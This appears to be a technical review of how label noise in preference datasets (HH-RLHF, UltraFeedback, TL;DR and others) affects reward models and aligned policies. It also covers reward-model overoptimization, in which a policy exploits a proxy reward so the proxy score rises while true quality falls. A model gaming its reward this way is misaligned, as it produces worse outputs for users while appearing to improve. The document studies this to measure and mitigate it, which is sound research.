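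People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, for cases where the same person had rated identical text at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and attributed 25 to the lack of any real opinion and 14 to a preference formed on the spot. Only four looked like carelessness, such as not reading the response, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. One person rated a chatbot's standard greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers relied on their own judgment to classify these few dozen cases, but their results suggest that more careful annotators would not remove all the noise.

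### How often judges agree

Most published agreement rates for preference data lie between 60% and 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Bai and colleagues compared the HH-RLHF crowdworkers with Anthropic researchers. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) quote a rate for TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares AI judges on BeaverTails, a set of safety labels. The other rates come from a table in Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*.

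| Dataset | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% |
| HH-RLHF | AI judge and crowdworkers | about 70% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge and visitors | 64–78% |
| SHP | Reward model and Reddit voters | 73.7% |
| TL;DR | Human annotators | 76% |
| BeaverTails | Pairs of AI judges | 80–90% |

UltraFeedback has a single judge, so agreement between judges can't be measured. The closest substitute is the share of chosen responses that changed when Argilla switched to mean ratings, which was about half.

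A disagreement rate is not an error rate. If two annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If annotators agree 76% of the time, each one is wrong about 14% of the time, not 24%, and at 63% agreement the error rate is about 24%, not 37%. Even these error rates are too high if some of the disagreement reflects real differences in preference.

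Gao, Alon and Metzler summarize their table by calling 20–40% of the pairs used in alignment noisy. Later papers repeat the range as a fact about datasets, which the table doesn't support. For example, *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) says that 20–40% of the pairs in open datasets may be corrupted. But the table's figure for SHP, 26.3%, is the share of pairs in which Cui and colleagues' reward model failed to predict the Reddit vote. It measures how noisy that reward model's labels would be, not how many of SHP's own labels are wrong.

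### Size, similarity and flipped labels

Shen and colleagues asked which properties of a preference dataset make for a good reward model. They used HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena (2024) and the 30K version of PKU-SafeRLHF, and left out Reddit data because of Reddit's terms. They built reward models from the language models OPT (350 million parameters), TinyLlama (1 billion), and Llama-2-7B in its base and chat versions. They tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on RewardBench, a benchmark where reward models pick the better of two responses to chat, safety and reasoning prompts.

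On held-out pairs, more data helped everywhere, though larger models gained less from each doubling. Gains were largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, averaging 2.4–4.7% per doubling. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. The choice of dataset mattered more than the amount of data. UltraFeedback gave the best chat scores, HH-RLHF the best reasoning scores and PKU-SafeRLHF the best safety scores. Training on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results on the safety comparisons than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF sample must have included pairs about harm, because the helpful part of that dataset contains fewer than 140,000 pairs.

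HH-RLHF has many more pairs of near-identical responses than UltraFeedback. To test whether a reward model learns more from pairs whose responses differ a lot, Shen and colleagues trained on dissimilar pairs only and compared the result with training on a random sample of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more, so the finding is limited by model size as much as by dataset.

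The noise test swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 30% of the training pairs and measured how much of its peak accuracy each reward model kept.

| Training data | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
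| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

They concluded that all four datasets are extremely tolerant of noise.

### What the flips really cost

This measure is flawed because a reward model that has learned nothing still scores 50%, which is 77% of a peak accuracy of 65%. A fairer measure is the share of the accuracy above 50% that remains, but calculating it requires the peak accuracies. Shen and colleagues show theirs only in a plot, while Zhang and colleagues report 68.05% on HH-RLHF and 72.60% on UltraFeedback for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

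With these peaks, Llama-2-7B's 78.9% of peak accuracy on HH-RLHF corresponds to an accuracy of 53.7%. That is 3.7 points above chance, compared with 18 at the peak, so about 20% of the advantage over guessing remains. On UltraFeedback, 93.3% of peak accuracy corresponds to 67.7%, and about 78% of the advantage remains. The peaks come from a different model, but the HH-RLHF result is poor for any plausible peak. A peak of 65% would leave 9% of the advantage, and 72% would leave 31%.

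But that one figure may be a fluke, because it is the lowest of the sixteen and both smaller models kept much more on the same data. Llama-2-7B-chat did too, but its makers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy directly after flipping 20% and 40% of the labels, and they also included Skywork, the curated mixture from late 2024.

| Training data | Tested on | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
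|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Held-out pairs | 68.1 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 72.6 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8 | 70.2 | 66.5 |
| Skywork | RewardBench | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback both keep about 55% of their advantage over guessing on held-out pairs. Shen and colleagues' measure would put the same results at 88% and 86%, suggesting robustness. With 20% flipped, HH-RLHF is more tolerant of noise than UltraFeedback, so the earlier study's finding that UltraFeedback is more tolerant does not replicate.

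The Skywork row contradicts two more of the earlier conclusions. Shen and colleagues suggested that better datasets can tolerate more noise, and they never saw one dataset overtake another as noise increased. Skywork starts 17 points above HH-RLHF on RewardBench and finishes almost 4 points below it. Flipping labels may do more harm to a carefully checked dataset than to HH-RLHF, whose labels were already noisy.

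Tolerance of label noise does seem to extend to safety comparisons. Shen and colleagues found that chat and safety scores held up until about 40% of the labels were flipped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. The model's safety scores stayed between 74% and 90% under every kind of noise except fully random labels. The two responses in a safety pair may be easier to tell apart, in which case fewer correct labels would be enough.

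### Why the policy can suffer more than the reward model

Gao, Alon and Metzler found a more alarming effect, in which ten percentage points more noise can cut the trained policy's win rate by thirty points. They trained a T5 policy with 770 million parameters on TL;DR and HH-RLHF. They describe the HH-RLHF data as the helpful part, although its 161,000 training pairs match the size of the whole dataset. A T5 reward model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. The SFT model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. The reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers corrupted a chosen share of the labels before training the policy on them with DPO. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new policy's response above the SFT model's.

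The thirty-point loss applies only to the steep end of their curve. Below 30% noise, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Losses of 20 to 30 points appeared only above 40% noise. Shen and colleagues also found that accuracy held up until 30–40% of labels were flipped, so the two studies largely agree on where the damage becomes serious.

The two studies also start with different amounts of label noise. In the experiments by Gao, Alon and Metzler, zero noise means every label matches the judge later used to score the policy. Shen and colleagues flipped labels that already contained errors. If a quarter of a dataset's labels are wrong, flipping 30% at random raises the share of wrong labels to only 40%, because some flips correct existing errors.

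The remaining difference comes from what each study measures. Suppose that annotators choose A over B with probability P, and that someone then flips a share η of the labels. A becomes the recorded choice with probability

P_noisy = (1 − η) · P + η · (1 − P)

If response A's reward is two points higher than B's, the probability that A is preferred is 88%. Flipping 30% of the labels lowers the probability that a label favors A to 65%, so the reward model learns a gap of about 0.63 points. It still ranks A above B, so its accuracy doesn't change. Shen and colleagues also found that predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they flipped more labels.

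The size of the reward gap matters for the policy. PPO maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty weighted by β, so cutting every reward gap to a third has the same effect as tripling β. DPO likewise trains the policy towards an implied gap of 0.63 instead of 2. In both cases the policy stays closer to the SFT model, and its win rate against that model moves towards 50%.

The formula also helps explain the steep end. Flipping multiplies the distance between P and 50% by 1 − 2η, which is 0.4 at 30% flips and 0.1 at 45%. For close pairs, the number of labels needed to detect a preference grows with the inverse square of that factor, so it takes about six times as many labels at 30% flips as with no flips, and a hundred times as many at 45%. If the dataset's size is fixed, training eventually starts to get the order wrong as well as the flip rate rises.

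If this account is right, label noise should hurt best-of-n less than it hurts DPO, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on two datasets, with GPT-5 as the judge. The table gives win rates against the SFT model with 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels flipped.

| Model | Method | HH-RLHF (helpful) | TL;DR |
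|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Best-of-20 | 80.0 / 78.3 / 69.7 | 79.4 / 76.4 / 69.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | Best-of-20 | 63.4 / 55.5 / 43.9 | 81.3 / 76.2 / 63.3 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | DPO | 75.4 / 68.2 / 58.2 | 73.9 / 65.4 / 54.5 |

Best-of-20 loses less than DPO in every comparison except Qwen on HH-RLHF, so in three of four. In all eight series, raising the share of flipped labels from 20% to 40% causes a larger loss than raising it from 0% to 20%, so the shape of the curve replicates across datasets, models and methods. The largest loss between 20% and 40% is 12.9 points, which is far less steep than a 30-point loss from a 10-point increase in noise, but the experiment didn't test flip rates above 40%.

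Gao, Alon and Metzler found that training still beat the SFT model at 45% noise, but noisy labels do not leave a benefit in every setting. With Qwen on HH-RLHF and 40% added label flips, best-of-20 wins only 43.9% of the time, so users would be better off without the reward model.

Which method does better also depends more on the dataset than on the noise level. On HH-RLHF, DPO beats best-of-20 at every noise level with both models, though in one case by only a tenth of a point. On TL;DR, best-of-20 does better every time.

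### Does cleaning help on every dataset?

If noise does harm, removing it should help. Yeh and Li (2025, *Clean First, Align Later*) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Some methods use GPT-4o or a group of reward models to find labels that look wrong, and others select pairs by properties of the text. Most have one version that removes the suspect pairs and another that flips their labels. Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset with DPO and scored the results with a separate reward model. They also reported how often each new policy won or tied against a baseline policy trained on uncleaned data. The reward scores are easier to interpret, because a policy identical to the baseline would get a perfect win-or-tie rate.

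| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of six reward models object | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip if most of six object | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if all six object | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove if GPT-4o objects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

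Only one of the 13 methods, removal by majority vote, improves the score on all four datasets, and it does not do so with every base model, training algorithm or scoring model. With four other base models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Mistral-7B, it always helped on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but lowered the score in two of four cases on UltraFeedback and three of four on HelpSteer2. With seven other training algorithms in place of DPO, it failed in two of 28 cases. On UltraFeedback, one of two alternative scoring models also gave a higher score without cleaning.

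Cleaning seems to help most on HH-RLHF, where 6,000 prompts, less than 4% of the data, gave better results than the full set. On UltraFeedback, only three of the 13 cleaning methods helped, and one method that discards the pairs with the smallest reward gaps did worse with each additional tenth it removed. Cleaning may be less effective on HelpSteer2 for a different reason: two of the six voting models, Skywork and INF-ORM, were trained on mixtures that include HelpSteer2, so they may have learned the labels they were supposed to check.

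The PKU-SafeRLHF scores should be read with caution. Removing only the pairs that all six models reject halves the score, but removing every pair that most of them reject, which includes those same pairs, raises it by a third. Label quality alone can hardly explain this, and the training runs on this dataset may vary a lot.

Flipping generally did worse than removal. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the majority vote rejected in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Neither response to such a prompt is worth learning from, so reversing the label doesn't help. This resembles the absence of opinion that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. Flipping can still work. In *RLTHF* (2025), reversing the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that conflicted with a model's output raised DPO's win rate over the SFT model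 from 51.0% to 55.7%. The same procedure on 20% of TL;DR's labels added only 0.8 points.

Hard-to-judge pairs may do more harm than mislabelled ones, at least on some data. Zhang and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF pairs by how a reward model's loss on them changed during training. Pairs with a steadily low loss seemed reliable, pairs with a high loss seemed mislabelled, and pairs with a fluctuating loss included many that people also found hard to judge. They trained separate reward models on subsets half the size of the full dataset and used each to train a policy. On both parts of HH-RLHF, the reliable subset produced a better policy than the full dataset. On the helpful part, the hard-to-judge subset produced the worst policy, which lost 47% of its comparisons and won 25%. On the harmless part, the policy from the hard-to-judge subset won slightly more often than it lost.

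Gao, Alon and Metzler got a compatible result with artificial noise. Keeping only pairs with a clear winner discarded more than half of the data but still helped when the noise fell mainly on close pairs. It didn't help when labels were flipped completely at random. Stronger KL penalties and more dropout, two standard ways to stop a model from fitting its data too closely, generally didn't help either.

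Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) correct for noise during training instead of deleting pairs. They invert the flipping formula so that training stops pushing the model toward labels that strongly conflict with its predictions. Their version of DPO beat ordinary DPO on HH-RLHF, TL;DR and UltraFeedback with every model they tried, up to 8 billion parameters. No method in the cleaning benchmark has as good a record across datasets, though these results come from the method's inventors. Their derivation also assumes that one response is always truly better, which treats all disagreement between people as error. *CleanRM* (2026) reports that two 8-billion-parameter policies scored higher on three safety benchmarks with noise-corrected reward models. All the reward models in that experiment were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF.

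Developers can also remove unreliable raters instead of unreliable pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They used ratings rather than preference pairs, taken from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people in the United States judged how harmful 150 prompts were. In the detailed results, 17 verdicts changed when the researchers kept only the more consistent raters, and 11 changed when they kept only the less consistent ones. The published figure matches the sum of the two, 28 of 150, so the effect of removing inconsistent raters is probably closer to 17 of 150, or 11.3%.

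The less consistent raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale, so removing them makes the labels stricter as well as less noisy. The direction of this change matters more for safety than its exact size. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

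## Does optimizing too hard against a reward model backfire on every dataset?

As optimization against a reward model continues, the policy produces a growing share of responses that the reward model overrates, and eventually quality falls even though the score still rises. Gao and colleagues measured this effect, called overoptimization, and described it with two short formulas.

Their prompts came from OpenAI's private InstructGPT data, so other researchers have since looked for the same pattern on open data. They found quality rises and then falls on TL;DR, Chatbot Arena, both parts of HH-RLHF, and AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions. In all these experiments, however, a model rather than a person judged the results.

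### The original experiment

Asking people to judge responses at every stage of training would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold reward model. A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the researchers always labeled the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They set aside a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. These smaller models, called proxies, imperfectly approximate the gold model, much as an ordinary reward model imperfectly approximates human judgment.

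The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, while the gold model gave that response −0.34. Results for single prompts vary erratically like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

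Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gold score, set to zero for that policy. The fitted laws are

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The number α describes how much optimization helps at first, and β describes how quickly the gains shrink and reverse. Both numbers come from fitting the curves to data, separately for each method. This β is not the KL penalty weight, which has the same symbol.

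The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning law has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't describe the very start of training. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried either predicted later results less well or needed an extra parameter.

### The same shape with a different peak

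The reinforcement learning law shows how much optimization is too much. Written out, it is R = αd − βd · log d, and its slope is

α − β · log d − β

The gold score peaks where this slope is zero, which gives

log d = α/β − 1, so d = e^(α/β − 1)

The KL divergence at the peak is the square of this number. Because α/β is in an exponent, a small change in β moves the peak a long way. The table uses invented values, with α = 1 in both columns.

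| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.36 | 1.79 |
| Gold score at a KL of 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| Gold score at a KL of 20.1 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 55 | 148 |

Suppose the two columns describe two preference datasets. Both curves rise and then fall, so overoptimization occurs on both datasets. But a developer who found the best stopping point on the β = 0.4 dataset and reused it on the other would finish 18% below the peak. Stopping at 7.4 when 20.1 would have been best leaves the developer only 9% below the peak. Under this law, stopping early is therefore safer on an unfamiliar dataset.

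Best-of-n is just as sensitive to its coefficients. Its law peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) With α = 1, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 raises the best n from about 150 to about 1,400.

In the original experiment, α for reinforcement learning hardly depended on the size of the proxy, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though the trend was less clean. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

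There is also a theoretical reason to expect β to depend on the dataset. Gao and colleagues first consider a proxy whose score is the gold score plus independent noise. If both parts follow a normal distribution, selecting responses for a high proxy score raises the gold score by only a fraction of the proxy's gain:

fraction = variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

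If the two variances are equal, a two-point gain in proxy reward corresponds to a one-point gain in true reward. This noise makes optimization less efficient, but it can't turn an improvement into a decline. The researchers think declines happen when the policy's responses no longer resemble the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but not beyond the lengths found there. The researchers attribute β mostly to such failures. If they are right, β depends on which responses a dataset contains, and two datasets could easily have different safe limits on optimization.

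The same reasoning suggests a remedy, which is to collect new labels on the policy's current responses and retrain the proxy during training. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay the same in every round, the reinforcement learning law predicts an additional gain of

β · d · log k

The gain is largest where β is largest, so new labels should help most on the datasets where overoptimization is worst. The researchers warn that the formula must fail for large k, because the law breaks down over very short distances.

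The paper's own evidence from other data is a footnote reporting visually similar results on WebGPT, a project that trained a model to answer questions using a web browser. The paper describes confirming the results in other settings as an important next step.

### AlpacaFarm and the effect of label noise

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment with open data and models. They used AlpacaFarm's instructions, a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, and proxy reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, and AlpacaFarm's makers had trained it on human preferences. The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. They also made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement.

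With PPO on AlpacaFarm, the gold score rose and then fell, as it had on OpenAI's data. With best-of-n and clean labels, overoptimization was hard to see, but the average gold score may begin to fall only beyond n = 12,500 (a KL divergence of about 8.4), the largest n the researchers could run. With 25% label noise, overoptimization became visible, and larger proxy models and more data improved results much as before. A team that had tried only best-of-n with clean labels might have reported that the finding did not replicate.

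Chance alone can also make a replication seem to fail. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring part and the order of the examples. Under best-of-n, some of the five overoptimized and others did not. The proxy with the worst loss on held-out pairs did not overoptimize. If two researchers each train one proxy, on two different datasets, and only one proxy overoptimizes, the difference may be due to the random seeds rather than the datasets.

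The two studies differ somewhat on the KL penalty. In the original experiment, it acted like early stopping: it limited how far the policy drifted but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on training settings. On AlpacaFarm with noisy labels, a penalty weight of 0.2 prevented the decline but considerably reduced quality. Combining several reward models allowed a much weaker penalty.

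Peak positions from different papers are not directly comparable because researchers estimate KL divergence in different ways. For PPO, Coste and colleagues took half the average squared log-ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities. If that log-ratio were 10 for every response, the KL divergence would be 10, but their estimate would be 50. The estimate is much closer to the true value when the policy has changed little. A safe KL limit from one paper could therefore be several times too high or too low in another, even with the same dataset.

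### One procedure on four datasets

The best evidence on whether the dataset matters comes from Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They applied the same procedure to TL;DR, Chatbot Arena, and the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter gold model on the original labels and used it to relabel all the pairs. They then trained some 770-million-parameter policies offline, directly on the relabelled pairs, and others online, using a preference model built from those pairs to judge new pairs of responses sampled from the policy throughout training.

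Both kinds of training used the same loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which resembles DPO but targets a fixed gap between the two responses instead of pushing them ever further apart. They differed only in where the responses and their labels came from. The researchers measured quality by how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to that of a fixed opponent, which they had trained online against the gold model.

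On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, with both online and offline training. Online training reached a higher peak on every dataset, but its advantage was larger on TL;DR and the helpful part of HH-RLHF than on Chatbot Arena and the harmless part of HH-RLHF.

Some of the unevenness may come from tuning. Tang and colleagues took their online training settings partly from earlier work that had tuned them extensively on TL;DR. They did not adjust these settings for the other datasets, although they noticed that the harmless part needed fewer training steps. For offline training, they tried many settings and pooled the results. That wider search makes the online advantage more convincing, but the reused settings may have favoured online training most on TL;DR.

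The researchers also report some evidence about the cause. As online training went on, the preference model's preferences matched the gold model's less and less often on the policy's new responses, which had drifted away from the pairs used to train the preference model. This fits Gao and colleagues' explanation for β.

### Why online training peaks higher

Online and offline training start from the same relabelled pairs, so the online advantage needs an explanation. Tang and colleagues tested five.

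| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied responses | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The stored responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policies | No better than the original pairs |
| The preference model judges pairs more accurately than an offline policy can | Compare each policy's accuracy on pairs with its win rate | The preference model is more accurate, but a policy's accuracy doesn't predict its win rate |
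| The loss function is unsuitable for stored pairs | Fine-tune only on the better response of each pair | The gap remains, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap shrinks slowly but remains; unclear on Chatbot Arena |

Training offline on the pairs from an online run, in their original order, reproduces the online run apart from small numerical differences. Shuffling the pairs removes most of online training's advantage, although a small amount of shuffling does no harm. It seems to matter that the policy learns from each pair around the time it would write such responses itself.

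That conclusion depends on the loss function. When the researchers fine-tuned only on the better response of each pair, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. With that loss, the variety of the responses does seem to explain the gap.

The result also depends on the dataset. Chatbot Arena is an exception or an unclear case in three of the five tests. If the researchers had used only that dataset, they could have concluded that online training does better because its responses are more varied, or that it has no advantage when the loss is suitable. They would have had no reason to suspect an exception if they had tested only on TL;DR.

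Finally, the researchers looked for a change to the stored pairs that would help offline training. Pairs with one response from the SFT model and one from an early online policy worked better than pairs with both responses from later policies. A greater contrast in quality between the two responses did not help by itself. Pairs seem to be more useful when they are close to the model that training starts from. But the new pairs were not clearly better than the original ones, and which did better depended on the dataset. The original pairs were already close to the starting model because the researchers had fine-tuned it on all their responses. So the experiment gives stronger evidence for avoiding pairs from later policies than for any way to narrow the gap.

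### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO shows a similar pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human-labelled pairs from TL;DR. They used three methods that train directly on pairs (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

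For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. When the penalty was weak, the largest models peaked after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, whereas the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. So on a single dataset, model size and method can determine whether overoptimization appears.

The reinforcement learning law fitted these results well when GPT-4's win rate replaced the gold score, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate, but they can't show which of the two laws describes it.

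In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues report the same pattern for DPO and SLiC on HH-RLHF, using a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. The pattern is therefore not confined to one dataset or model family. But the dataset and the model changed together, so this result can't separate their effects on the position of the peak.

The researchers trained only one model per setting and evaluated it on 256 prompts. With that many prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points. A drop of a few points between neighbouring settings could therefore be chance. The evidence for overoptimization is that many of the curves have a similar shape.

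Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to the weakness of DPO described earlier, that probability can move to responses outside the dataset. Disagreement between annotators can make this worse. Suppose two annotators disagree about which of responses A and B is better. The DPO loss is then at its lowest whenever A and B have both gained or lost probability by the same factor, even if both become extremely rare and a third response, which no annotator has seen, replaces them. Datasets with more disagreement could therefore be more prone to overoptimization, but the researchers did not test this.

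### Accuracy is a weak warning

Tracing how output quality rises and then falls as a model is optimized against a reward model requires many training runs, so developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs. If accuracy predicted overoptimization, researchers could use the many published accuracy figures to compare datasets without doing those runs.

A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench only loosely predicts how much a policy improves when optimized against it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different share of its labels flipped. Each served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The researchers measured each proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and how much of the possible gain a policy achieved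 when optimized against that proxy. The Spearman correlation between the two measures, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

A proxy's accuracy on one kind of prompt can be an even weaker predictor of the policy's results on those prompts. After PPO, the correlation between the two was 0.53 for safety prompts and 0.15 for mathematics prompts.

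If a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy alone would determine how much overoptimization occurs. Wen and colleagues derived that relationship and found proxies that didn't follow it. Whether overoptimization appeared also depended on the choice of gold model. When the gold model was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell, even under strong best-of-n selection. With a gold model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the gold score fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy.

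Gao and colleagues had hoped that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would resist optimization equally well, regardless of their size or the amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this, mostly from averages over several seeds. Such averages can hide large variation between individual models, as the five proxies of Coste and colleagues show. Among DPO models of a given size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs and the quality of the policy's summaries.

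This limits what the previous section's label-noise experiments can show about overoptimization. A reward model that keeps most of its accuracy with 30% of its labels flipped may still fail much sooner under optimization.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers repeated the basic experiment with an ordinary reward model while testing new ones designed to resist overoptimization. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy using PPO with a very small KL penalty. With the ordinary reward model, the score from a 7-billion-parameter gold model rose and later declined. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) used a stronger KL penalty and several base models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For a TinyLlama model trained against an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With the improved reward model, the gold score stayed much higher but still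 declined after its peak.

Both papers used AlpacaFarm for these tests, so they confirm the pattern on newer models but not on another dataset. Xue also trained reward models on HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback but reports only their accuracy. Fu and Xue also report only accuracy for HH-RLHF and WebGPT.

Overoptimization may also be unusually easy to find on AlpacaFarm. In Xue's results, ordinary reward models built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 55.6% accuracy on AlpacaFarm, little better than guessing, compared with 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 64.6% on SHP. Of the six datasets, AlpacaFarm had the lowest accuracy with all four base models Xue compared. Accuracy is a weak guide to overoptimization, but a reward model that is wrong this often gives a policy many errors to exploit.

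Gao, Coste, Tang, Rafailov and their colleagues did not measure the curve on UltraFeedback, HelpSteer or SHP either. Their results make a rise and fall likely on these datasets but don't show where the peak would be. This is a practical problem for the many researchers who still train on UltraFeedback, because they can't assume that a KL divergence that was safe in the AlpacaFarm or TL;DR experiments is also safe there.

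### What a gold model leaves out

When a gold model supplies the labels, a new dataset brings new prompts and responses but no human disagreement. The original labels of HH-RLHF, for example, seem to contain more disagreement than those of TL;DR, but that difference disappears once a gold model has relabelled both datasets, because each is then labelled by a single standard. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, each gold model learned from its own dataset's labels, so the standard varied between datasets even though the level of disagreement did not. A model trained on the harmless part of HH-RLHF, for instance, rewards different things from one trained on summaries.

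The missing disagreement could well affect the result. On AlpacaFarm, adding 25% noise turned a barely visible decline under best-of-n into an obvious one. Random flips also imitate human disagreement only crudely, because they affect clear and close pairs equally often, while people probably disagree mostly about close ones. Overoptimization might therefore start earlier on HH-RLHF than on TL;DR with the original labels, even if the two datasets look alike with gold labels.

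A gold model can also share the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models tend to be correlated, and their riddle is an example. From 30,000 responses, the proxy picked one about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this response 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave "A sponge", which most people would surely prefer. If both models overrate the same things, the gold score can keep rising after quality has begun to fall. A falling gold score can also be misleading, because a heavily optimized policy writes text that is unlike the gold model's training data too, so the drop may partly reflect the gold model's errors.

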